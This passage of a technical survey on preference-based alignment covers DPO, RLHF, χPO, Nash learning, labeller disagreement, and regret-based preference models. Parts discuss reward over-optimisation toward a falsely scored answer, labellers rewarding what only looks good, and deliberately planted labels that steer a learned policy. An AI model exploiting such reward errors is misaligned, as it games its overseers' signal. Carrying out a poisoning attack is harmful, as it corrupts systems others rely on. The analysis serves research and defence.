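With the KL penalty alone, the true reward does not exceed about 1.13 for any $\beta$, because a penalty small enough to strongly favour A favours J even more. The stronger penalty is too restrictive at $\beta=1$ but allows a much better policy at $\beta=0.2$.

The same change works without a reward model. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces DPO's implicit reward with

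$$\beta\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right]$$

and limits how large the difference between two such rewards can get. For an answer that has become rarer than under $\mu$, the logarithm still dominates. For one that has become ten times as common, the logarithm is 2.3 and the new term is 10. With a suitable $\beta$, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa(\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

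for any policy $\pi$ one chooses to compare it with. $J$ is the expected true reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $V$ is the limit on differences in implicit reward. The bound depends on the coverage of $\pi$ alone, whereas bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. In the example, those coefficients are 5 for always answering A and 100 for always answering J, and the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion.

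The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the pairs come from $\mu$, and that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. The best $\beta$ depends on $\kappa(\pi)$, which nobody knows in advance. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 3,000 when $R=4$, so the formula is more useful for comparing methods than for deciding how many labels to buy.

A simpler and more common remedy is to add a term to DPO that imitates answers from $\mu$. Huang and colleagues prove that this doesn't in general give the same protection. Earlier guarantees for it assumed that any mixture of two policies in the class is also in the class, which isn't true of language models with a fixed architecture.

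### Why DPO needs broader coverage

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts it as an advantage that DPO can train on responses from any model. But DPO's loss doesn't control the probability of answers outside the dataset, as likelihood displacement already showed. Song and colleagues show that even a small error in the implicit reward can therefore do harm. Suppose that $\mu$ gives only answers A and B, and that their implicit rewards are both too low by 0.1. Both probabilities are then multiplied by $e^{-0.1/\beta}$, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. The loss is about 10% of the total with $\beta=1$ and 63% with $\beta=0.1$.

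Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, DPO can return an arbitrarily bad policy, as measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. Their proof uses answers that $\mu$ never produces, for which the penalty is infinite. Real language models give every answer some probability, so in practice the policy would be very bad rather than infinitely bad.

RLHF has more protection because it computes the penalty on the policy's own samples. The policy it returns must score at least as well on the training objective as $\mu$ does, and $\mu$ pays no penalty. The penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\mu)$ therefore can't exceed the gain in learned reward. If learned rewards range from 0 to $R$, the KL divergence is at most $R/\beta$, and local coverage within that distance is enough. For both learners, the loss compared with the best policy is at most proportional to

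$$K\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the reward on $\mu$'s answers. DPO needs the global $K$ and RLHF only the local one. The advantage can be small, however. With $R=4$ and $\beta=1$, the permitted KL divergence is 4, and a policy that far from $\mu$ could give J about 93% of the time. The local $K$ is then 93 instead of 100.

Song and colleagues propose HyPO, a fix based on this theory. It trains on the comparisons with DPO's loss and adds a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from $\mu$, estimated from text the current policy generates. This text needs neither labels nor a reward model. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO still did worse than PPO, so controlling the distance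 from $\mu$ accounts for only part of RLHF's advantage.

Even HyPO's policies are much further from $\mu$ than χPO's theory would allow. If no answer can become more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely, the KL divergence can't exceed $\log(1+R/\beta)$, which is 4.4 for $R=4$ and $\beta=0.05$.

Poor coverage of individual answers doesn't always matter, because a model can generalise through shared features. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers described by 16 features, with 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and RLHF made the best answer more likely, even though it was never in the data, and made the preferred answers in the data less likely. Likelihood displacement can therefore be a sign of successful generalisation. When the researchers removed the shared features, DPO moved probability to unseen answers without information about their quality. The number of physics terms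 is also a shared feature, and it produced J's false score. Generalisation therefore helps only if the features that explain the labels also matter for new answers.

### The shape of the loss

Coverage also interacts with the choice of loss. According to *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), almost any loss for binary classification can be turned into a direct method. DPO uses the logistic loss and IPO the squared loss. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) bound the quality of the resulting policy in terms of the coverage of the data and the curvature of the loss.

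Curvature matters because training never reaches the exact minimum. If the loss is almost flat around its minimum, a policy with nearly the lowest loss can still be very different from the best one, whereas if the loss curves steeply, the policy must be close to the best one. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of the logistic loss falls from 0.25 when the two implicit rewards are equal to 0.007 when they differ by 5.

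In a small experiment on summaries, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss did better than the logistic loss, as their theory predicts. Using the policy's probabilities alone, without $\mu$, made the results slightly but consistently worse, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' test of a uniform $\mu$. This result doesn't contradict SimPO's success, because the theory leaves out SimPO's length adjustment.

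The advantage of the squared loss is less certain. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reports that DPO beat IPO on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length, by 15.1 to 11.8 with Mistral 7B and by 18.2 to 14.4 with Llama 3 8B. A flat loss is only one of several things that can go wrong, and the best loss seems to depend on the task and the settings.

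### Learning from the current policy

New comparisons are most useful when they come from the policy in training. Only 2% of pairs sampled from $\mu$ compare J with a different answer. Once over-optimisation has raised J's share to 69%, 43% of pairs sampled from the policy do, and J loses to A 88% of the time. Labellers therefore see an error more often as the policy exploits it more. They could not correct Christiano and colleagues' Pong policy in this way, because all its labels came from the start of training.

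Researchers also call training "online" when the policy generates new answers but a learned reward model, not a person, judges them. In 2024 Tang and colleagues ran controlled experiments on why online methods do better, testing whether the data, the optimisation, the loss or the size of the model could explain it. According to Song and colleagues, the work concluded that sampling from the current policy is indispensable.

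Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, explain how such samples can help without more human judgements. They divide a learner's error into three parts. The first is error in the reward, which only more labels can reduce. The second comes from seeing only a few answers to each prompt, and sampling more answers reduces it. The third comes from seeing only a few prompts, and adding unlabelled prompts, which are cheap, reduces it. In simulations, using both extra answers and prompts worked best, even when the policy and the reward model had equally good features. Language models may benefit less, since extra prompts barely helped in Swamy and colleagues' experiments.

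Zhang and colleagues argue that Tang and colleagues overlooked the quality of the reward model. They trained one reward model, treated its preferences as the ground truth, and used it to label a public dataset of dialogues. They then compared ordinary DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO. In each round, as in Swamy and colleagues' online DPO, a second reward model picked the best and worst of the policy's new answers. This second model learned from the same labels as ordinary DPO but again predicted preferences more accurately than the implicit reward did. It was also less prone to overfitting. When they flipped labels at random, the implicit reward could memorise them all, while the reward model did no better than guessing. That may not hold at every scale, since Ouyang and colleagues' much larger reward model did overfit.

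If the reward model is the source of the benefit, a learner might get it without sampling new answers. Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, keeps the original pairs but softens their labels. Where DPO's target probability for the preferred answer is 1, DP3O's is

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\hat p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that this answer wins. If $\hat p$ is 0.73 for A over B and $\alpha=0.5$, the target is 0.865. The best-fitting gap in implicit reward is then 1.86 instead of infinite. Fisch and colleagues' distillation also gives finite targets, but it matches differences in reward rather than probabilities.

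The next table shows results for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each figure is the average of a method's win rate against the starting model and its win rate against the preferred answers in the dataset. The last two columns show results after the researchers flipped some of the labels.

| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
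| Reward distillation | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but with clean labels it closes only about half of the gap. It trains in 1.55 hours instead of 2.67. The remaining gap suggests that new answers have some value of their own, at least when the reward model is good.

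With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO did far worse than every other method, and it got worse with each round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%. The reward model had learned almost nothing from these labels, and fresh answers couldn't correct it because it was also the judge of those answers. Iterative DPO still treated the reward model's choices as certain and trained on them in every round.

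In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid that risk by using new answers only to control the distance from $\mu$, as HyPO does. Their method makes small random changes to the policy and checks whether each one makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update, and takes a smaller step if the policy's own samples show it moving too far from $\mu$. They prove a guarantee under local coverage, but stress that limiting the KL divergence doesn't itself provide coverage.

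None of these methods can learn that J is false if nobody has labelled an answer like it. The learner has to ask people for new comparisons, and *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose them. Its learner uses the existing comparisons to estimate which rewards are plausible and how likely each one is. It then draws two of these rewards at random, finds the best policy for each, runs both policies, and asks a person to compare the resulting trajectories. The two policies behave differently mainly where the data leave the reward uncertain, so the new labels go where coverage is poor. Larger initial datasets and more competent raters reduced the number of new comparisons needed for a good policy. Telling the learner how reliable the original rater was also helped.

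## Labels that do not come from one reward

Most guarantees for RLHF and DPO assume that one reward, plus random noise, generated every label. Real labels come from many people, who disagree, miss things, make mistakes and sometimes lie. Both methods still fit a single reward to these labels, and that reward may not match any person's preferences.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose three groups of equal size judge the answers about ice. The first group wants accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. The second wants detail, then confidence, and ranks them B, C, A. The third wants something short and confident and ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This pattern is called a *Condorcet cycle*.

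No reward can reproduce these majorities, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If people compare every pair equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons and the fitted rewards are equal, so RLHF and DPO return $\mu$ unchanged. If people compare A with B ten times as often as either other pair, the fitted rewards are 0.59 for A, 0.29 for C and 0 for B. C now ranks above B only because people compared A with B more often, even though two thirds of people prefer B to C.

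Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward can reproduce all the majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also show that if each labeller's ranking is a random draw and there are three or more labellers, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

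A cycle among three bad answers does little harm if some other answer beats all three. The chance that such an answer exists falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with three labellers and $n$ answers. The random model also assumes that no answer is overwhelmingly favoured in advance, but most people would agree on at least part of the ranking for a factual question.

### A policy that no other policy beats

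When every answer loses to some other answer, a random mixture can still avoid losing. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, define a *von Neumann winner* as a set of probabilities $w$ such that

$$\sum_a w(a)\,P(a\text{ beats }b)\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every answer }b.$$

In the cycle above, a policy that gives each answer a third of the time meets this condition. It wins against any fixed answer with probability $\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac23+\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac12$.

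In a game where two players each choose an answer and a random labeller picks the one they prefer, a von Neumann winner is a mixed strategy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. Both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy always exists. If one answer beats every other, the von Neumann winner always gives that answer.

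Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this idea into a learner for language models. They first train a *preference model*, which reads two answers together and predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. It doesn't give either answer a score of its own, so it can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy $\pi$ that does best against its strongest opponent $\pi'$, with the usual penalty on distance from $\mu$ for both:

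$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\mu).$$

Here $\tau$ does the job that $\beta$ does in RLHF. The game has a unique Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone, and both players use the same policy in it. Against a fixed opponent, the best policy has the same form as in RLHF, so the solution satisfies

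$$\pi^*(y)\propto\mu(y)\,e^{P(y\text{ beats }\pi^*)/\tau}.$$

An answer's "reward" is therefore its chance of beating the policy's own answers. For the cycle above, with $\tau=0.1$ and the original $\mu$ probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.22, 0.41 and 0.38. B gains the most because it usually beats C, the most likely answer under $\mu$.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that if the payoff is the difference between two rewards, instead of the probability of winning, Nash learning returns exactly the RLHF policy. When the payoff is a probability, the Nash and RLHF policies generally differ even if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because a probability can't exceed 1 however large the difference in reward.

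### The costs of Nash learning

Nash learning needs at least two answers for every update. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove that one policy can solve the game by playing against itself, because the game is symmetric. This avoids the more obvious approach of training two policies against each other, which is unstable and takes more memory. Their method samples several trajectories from the policy, compares them with each other, and uses each one's share of wins as its reward. In simulated robot tasks, it learned from fewer samples than methods with a reward model. When the preferences formed a cycle, it found the right mixture of behaviours, while the reward-based method always settled on one.

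Their guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, which is awkward for a large language model because it requires storing them all. Munos and colleagues avoid this by having the policy play against a blend of itself and $\mu$. They prove that after $T$ steps the latest policy is within a KL divergence of $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ of the solution, although the proof assumes that the probability of each answer can be adjusted separately.

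Munos and colleagues also tested the method on Reddit summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. Their best version beat an RLHF policy in 60% of comparisons. A version that trained only against $\mu$ won 15%, so the choice of opponent matters a great deal. They warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because they didn't tune the settings and the two methods rely on different learned models.

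The von Neumann winner can also favor an answer that doesn't have the highest average win rate. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, but the von Neumann winner gives C two thirds of the time and A and B a sixth each. It gives C most often because only C usually beats A, and it gives B rarely because B loses so badly to A. If C is false, the policy gives a false answer two thirds of the time, even though no other policy beats it more than half the time.

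### Labellers who want different things

Cycles are not the only problem with combining people's preferences. Suppose that 70% of people value A above B by 2, and the other 30% value B above A by 8. On average, people value B more, by $0.3\times8-0.7\times2=1$. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, the share of labels that favour A is

$$0.7\,\sigma(2)+0.3\,\sigma(-8)\approx0.62.$$

The fitted reward is therefore 0.48 higher for A than for B. If $\mu$ gives the two answers equally often and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF and DPO return a policy that gives A 99% of the time, while the policy that maximises average value under the same penalty would almost always give B. Nash learning also favours A, since A wins most comparisons. The minority already chooses B almost every time, so the labels would hardly change if they valued B above A by 80 instead of 8.

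Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't available to the learner, such as the labeller's identity, the instructions they followed, or even the day of the week. They prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. This agrees with the earlier condition for the best fit, that each answer's expected number of wins must equal its actual number.

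Even when people disagree, the Borda count and the average value usually rank answers in the same order, provided that people's values vary around each answer's average independently and in the same way for every answer. The two rankings can differ when some people care much more than others about a particular answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training removes the information from its answers. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

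A better algorithm can't solve this with the same data. If everyone valued A above B by 0.48, 62% of labels would favour A, the same share as in the mixed population, even though B has the higher average value there. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can learn the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons under any continuous model of how people choose.

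Shirali and colleagues also show that DPO's implicit reward follows the Borda count, with each opponent weighted by how often it appears in the data. In one example, half of the people value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer is the best on average. When the third answer makes up 2% of the responses in the dataset, DPO ranks the second answer highest, but at 4% it ranks the first answer highest. More data wouldn't change this, because the theory already assumes unlimited labels. They looked for the same effect in 1,519 opinion-survey questions, using rewards estimated from the responses. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions, and the top option for 9%.

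### Using information about the labellers

Even anonymous labels can show where people seem to disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model give each answer a range of scores. In one version, the scores for each answer follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and

$$P(y\text{ beats }y')=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m(y)-m(y')}{\sqrt{v(y)+v(y')}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A high variance suggests that people judge the answer by different standards. A cautious developer can then train the policy on a low score from the range instead of the mean.

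They tested this on a public dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then had the reward models score pairs of answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer did so in 32% of pairs when they used the mean, but only 13% when they used the bottom 1% of the range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The benefit came from scoring disputed answers cautiously. That makes sense for dangerous requests, but it would also penalise an answer that a minority badly needs and everyone else dislikes.

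To estimate the average value itself, the learner needs to know something about who gave which label. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset that links pairs of labels from the same person. These links help to estimate how much the reward gap $\Delta$ between two answers varies from person to person, and the learner can then correct the predicted share of votes:

$$P(y\text{ beats }y')\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta),$$

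where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of $\sigma$. This is only an approximation for modest disagreement. For A against B in the mixed population, $\bar\Delta=-1$ and the variance is 21, so the formula predicts that A wins with a "probability" of 1.22.

Longer records of each person's choices don't remove the problem completely. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs pairs of populations that a given number of repeated comparisons per person can't distinguish, even though their average values rank the answers in opposite orders.

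With much richer data, an exact method exists. Suppose there are several equally common types of people, and one person of each type labels every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that they all choose $y$ rather than all choosing $y'$ are

$$\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u},$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the gap for type $u$. The exponent is the average gap multiplied by the number of types, so a version of DPO that trains only on unanimous pairs learns the right policy. Unfortunately, Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss of this general kind that learns the right policy must discard every pair on which people disagree. In an experiment with three simulated types, the unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the true average ranking from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs.

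As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the data for DPO. This uses all the labels, but the developer has to identify the types and train a separate model for each one.

### How far the result can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value a learner can lose. They let each person's values range from 0 to 1 and assume that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(s\,[u(y)-u(y')])$, where $s$ describes how reliably people choose. With $s=5$, a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. *Distortion* is the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the learner returns. In the mixed population, if each group's less preferred answer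 is worth nothing to it, A is worth 1.4 on average and B 2.4, so always answering A has a distortion of 1.7.

They prove that if each person gives only one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is about 2.5 for $s=5$. In the worst case, a small minority values one answer very highly and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison is a tie overall, so the labels contain no sign of which answer is special.

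Nash learning achieves this limit. The proof uses the fact that the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy $\pi_{\text{best}}$ that has the highest average value. Because values lie between 0 and 1, a straight-line bound on $\sigma$ turns this win rate into a statement about average values $U$:

$$0\le P(\pi_{\text{Nash}}\text{ beats }\pi_{\text{best}})-\tfrac12\le \tfrac{s}{4}\,U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})-\big(\sigma(s)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(\pi_{\text{best}}).$$

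Rearranging gives the limit above. The result holds for any $\mu$, any limit on the distance from $\mu$, and any way of choosing the pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing.

RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. If the policy can move arbitrarily far from $\mu$, and the two answers in each pair are independent samples, their worst-case distortion is at most the square of the Nash figure, or 6.4 for $s=5$. If the policy has to stay near $\mu$, the distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example in which nearly every comparison involves a popular answer that $\mu$ almost never gives. The policy effectively has to choose between two other answers, but their fitted rewards depend mostly on how often each one beats the popular answer. An answer that only a tiny minority likes can then get a higher reward than one that most people find somewhat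 useful. The example needs data very different from $\mu$'s answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the pairs come from $\mu$ itself.

Brodkey and Tamez (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the Nash guarantee covers the average over the whole population but doesn't extend to subgroups. In the mixed population, for example, Nash learning gives the 30% nothing they want. If the subgroups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately for each one.

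### Whether average value is the right target

One could reply that the learner is right to choose A in the mixed population, since most people prefer it. Elections also give each person one vote, however strongly they feel. Weighing one person's 8 against another's 2 assumes a common scale of value, which preference comparisons can't provide. Siththaranjan and colleagues worry about neglected minorities, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues use the average as their target but call the choice a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

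This is a reasonable defence of majority rule, but not of RLHF or DPO, which follow Borda count and can disagree with the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone labels accordingly. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the fitted reward puts B first. Nash learning without a penalty would always choose A, so someone who wants majority rule has a good reason to prefer Nash learning to RLHF or DPO.

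Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If half of the people who rank A first falsely label C above B, B's win rate falls to 55% and A moves into first place. The false labels also raise C's win rate from 20% to 35%.

A third possible target is the distribution of responses that labellers preferred. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) train a policy to match this distribution without assuming the Bradley–Terry model or any other model of how people choose. With only A and B from the mixed population, compared equally often, this policy would give A 62% of the time and B 38%. They prove that the policy approaches the distribution as the data grow, if the model can represent it and $\mu$ is a fixed blend of the preferred and rejected responses. They call the distribution the "true human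 preference", but note that the term doesn't mean a preference that everyone shares.

### Labellers who see only part of the picture

Labellers can also agree with each other and still be wrong, because they don't know everything that matters. In 2024, Lang and colleagues studied what happens when people judge behaviour they can only partly observe and may reward what merely looks good.

Suppose none of the labellers can check the physics in the ice example. They still value A at 2 and B at 1, but C seems as good as A to them, so they value it at 2 as well. With $\beta=1$ and the original $\mu$, the learned policy gives C 62% of the time, up from 50%. Training therefore lowers the model's true average reward from 0.70 to 0.63.

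These labels fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with the apparent values as the rewards. The problem therefore doesn't show up in the data, and more labels from the same people would only reinforce the learner's high estimate of C. Nash learning and better coverage don't help either. The labellers need a way to learn more about the answers, such as reliable sources or enough time to check them. Otherwise they may rely on quick signs of quality, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers seem to have done with copied text.

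### Wrong and planted labels

Random mistakes do less harm. Flipping a fifth of all labels at random lowers A's win rate against B from 73% to 64%, and against C from 88% to 73%. If people compare every pair equally often, A's fitted leads over B and C shrink from 1 and 2 to about 0.52 and 1.04, but the order stays the same and the policy stays closer to $\mu$. Researchers who know the error rate can include it in the model, as Christiano and colleagues did, and recover the original gaps from enough data.

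Someone who plants labels deliberately can make all the errors point in the same direction. Nika and colleagues study this as the reverse of the usual learning problem. Instead of asking which policy a dataset produces, they choose a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and ask how few comparisons $D'$ someone would have to add to the existing data $\bar D$ so that

$$L(\bar D\cup D',\mu)\approx\pi^\dagger.$$

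A large number means the learner is hard to manipulate. For RLHF without a penalty on distance from $\mu$, the bounds depend on the number of states and actions, how precisely the policy must match the target, and the size and variety of the existing data. With the penalty, they depend on $\beta$ and the gap between the target and $\mu$ instead of the number of states and actions. For DPO, the bounds depend on the size of the existing dataset and on the parameters of the target policy and $\mu$. With no existing data, the number grows roughly with the square of the distance between those parameters.

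Nika and colleagues conclude that as the target moves further from $\mu$, DPO becomes harder to manipulate relative to RLHF and tends to stay closer to $\mu$. The result is uninformative when the target is near $\mu$ or the existing dataset is large, because the lower bound for DPO is then zero or negative. The analysis also assumes simple policies based on known features and an attacker who knows everything about the learner.

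This result may also not carry over to language models, because the version of DPO that Nika and colleagues analyse has an extra penalty that pulls the policy's parameters towards those of $\mu$. Their lower bound is proportional to the strength of that penalty. Ordinary DPO lacks this penalty, and with unanimous labels its loss keeps falling as the policy moves away from $\mu$. A distant target also generally requires larger reward weights, which makes RLHF harder to manipulate too, so the size of DPO's advantage is uncertain.

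In 2024, Mandal and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues proposed versions of RLHF and DPO designed to tolerate corrupted data.

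## One label for a long trajectory

A label comparing two long trajectories doesn't show which steps made one better than the other, even if the label is honest and well informed. Suppose two coding agents each take 200 actions to fix the same bug, and a person prefers the first result. The learner has to use that one bit of information to raise or lower the probabilities of 400 actions, although the winner probably made some mistakes and the loser probably did some things well. Working out which steps deserve credit is called the *credit assignment problem*. How a learner should solve it depends partly on what people judge when they compare trajectories.

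### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

Most learners assume that people tend to prefer the segment with the larger *partial return*, which is the sum of its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) proposes instead that people judge segments by how far each action fell short of the best one available.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected future reward from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the same quantity if the first action is $a$. The difference $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$ is the *advantage* of the action, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The *regret* of a segment is

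$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

and the chance that a person prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is $\sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau')-\text{regret}(\tau)\big)$.

Suppose a delivery van is three moves from its goal and every move gives a reward of -1. In one segment, the van makes two moves towards the goal and ends up next to it. In another, it makes two moves away from it.

| Segment | Partial return | Moves still needed | Regret |
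|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | 5 | 4 |

If people judge by partial return, they choose each segment half the time. If they judge by regret, they choose the first one 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what people would do.

Regret also accounts for a bad starting state. Knox and colleagues describe a car that escapes a crash with a scrape and another that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. The first car has the lower partial return, because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, but its driver made the better decisions.

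The two models agree when both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end, and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions, so the distinction matters mainly for segments, trajectories with different starting states, and environments that involve chance.

Partial return can also leave the goal of a task undetermined. Adding 2 to the reward for every move doesn't change the difference between two segments of equal length, so the labels fit a reward of +1 per move as well as they fit a reward of −1. But with a reward of +1 per move, the optimal policy is for the van never to arrive. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which policies are optimal, and that comparisons based on partial return sometimes don't.

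### Which account fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a 10-by-10 grid in which a van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They taught people the rewards as sums of money, let them drive the van, then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After they removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

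On preferences held back for testing, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing. A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 54% for partial return. Regret fits better, but both models leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

The difference affected the learned policies more when labels were scarce. Both models always led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 20 to 90. The researchers had also collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return learner, which, without them, did worse than random driving.

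How researchers ask for a preference can change what people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this with a similar driving task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. When people saw each segment's partial return or regret, their choices fitted that measure more closely, although nobody had told them to use it. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" moved them slightly towards regret, but with nine people per group the change wasn't statistically significant.

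If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, the learner mistakes the advantage for a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mistake. Lin and Brown (2026) point out in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that maximising the advantage still leads to an equivalent optimal policy, since the best actions score zero and all others score less. This holds only if the fit is accurate. If errors make a loop of actions score slightly above zero, the policy can gain by repeating it forever.

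### Learning a policy from regret

A learner that accepts the regret model can skip the reward altogether. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a known property of the best policy in reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which is that its log-probabilities are proportional to the advantages. With the usual penalty on distance from $\mu$, the relation becomes

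$$A^*(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)},$$

where the values behind $A^*$ now include future penalties. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses this version. Substituting it into the regret model gives

$$P(\tau\text{ beats }\tau')=\sigma\!\left(\sum_{\tau}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}-\sum_{\tau'}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a'_t\mid s'_t)}{\mu(a'_t\mid s'_t)}\right).$$

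Contrastive preference learning (CPL) fits the policy to this formula by maximum likelihood. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same state. CPL doesn't need a shared starting state, because regret subtracts the value of every state, so there is no $Z$ to cancel.

Like DPO, CPL has difficulty with actions outside the dataset, because many policies can have the same loss. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected segment a weight below 1. Raising the probability of both segments then lowers the loss, which keeps the policy closer to the actions in the data.

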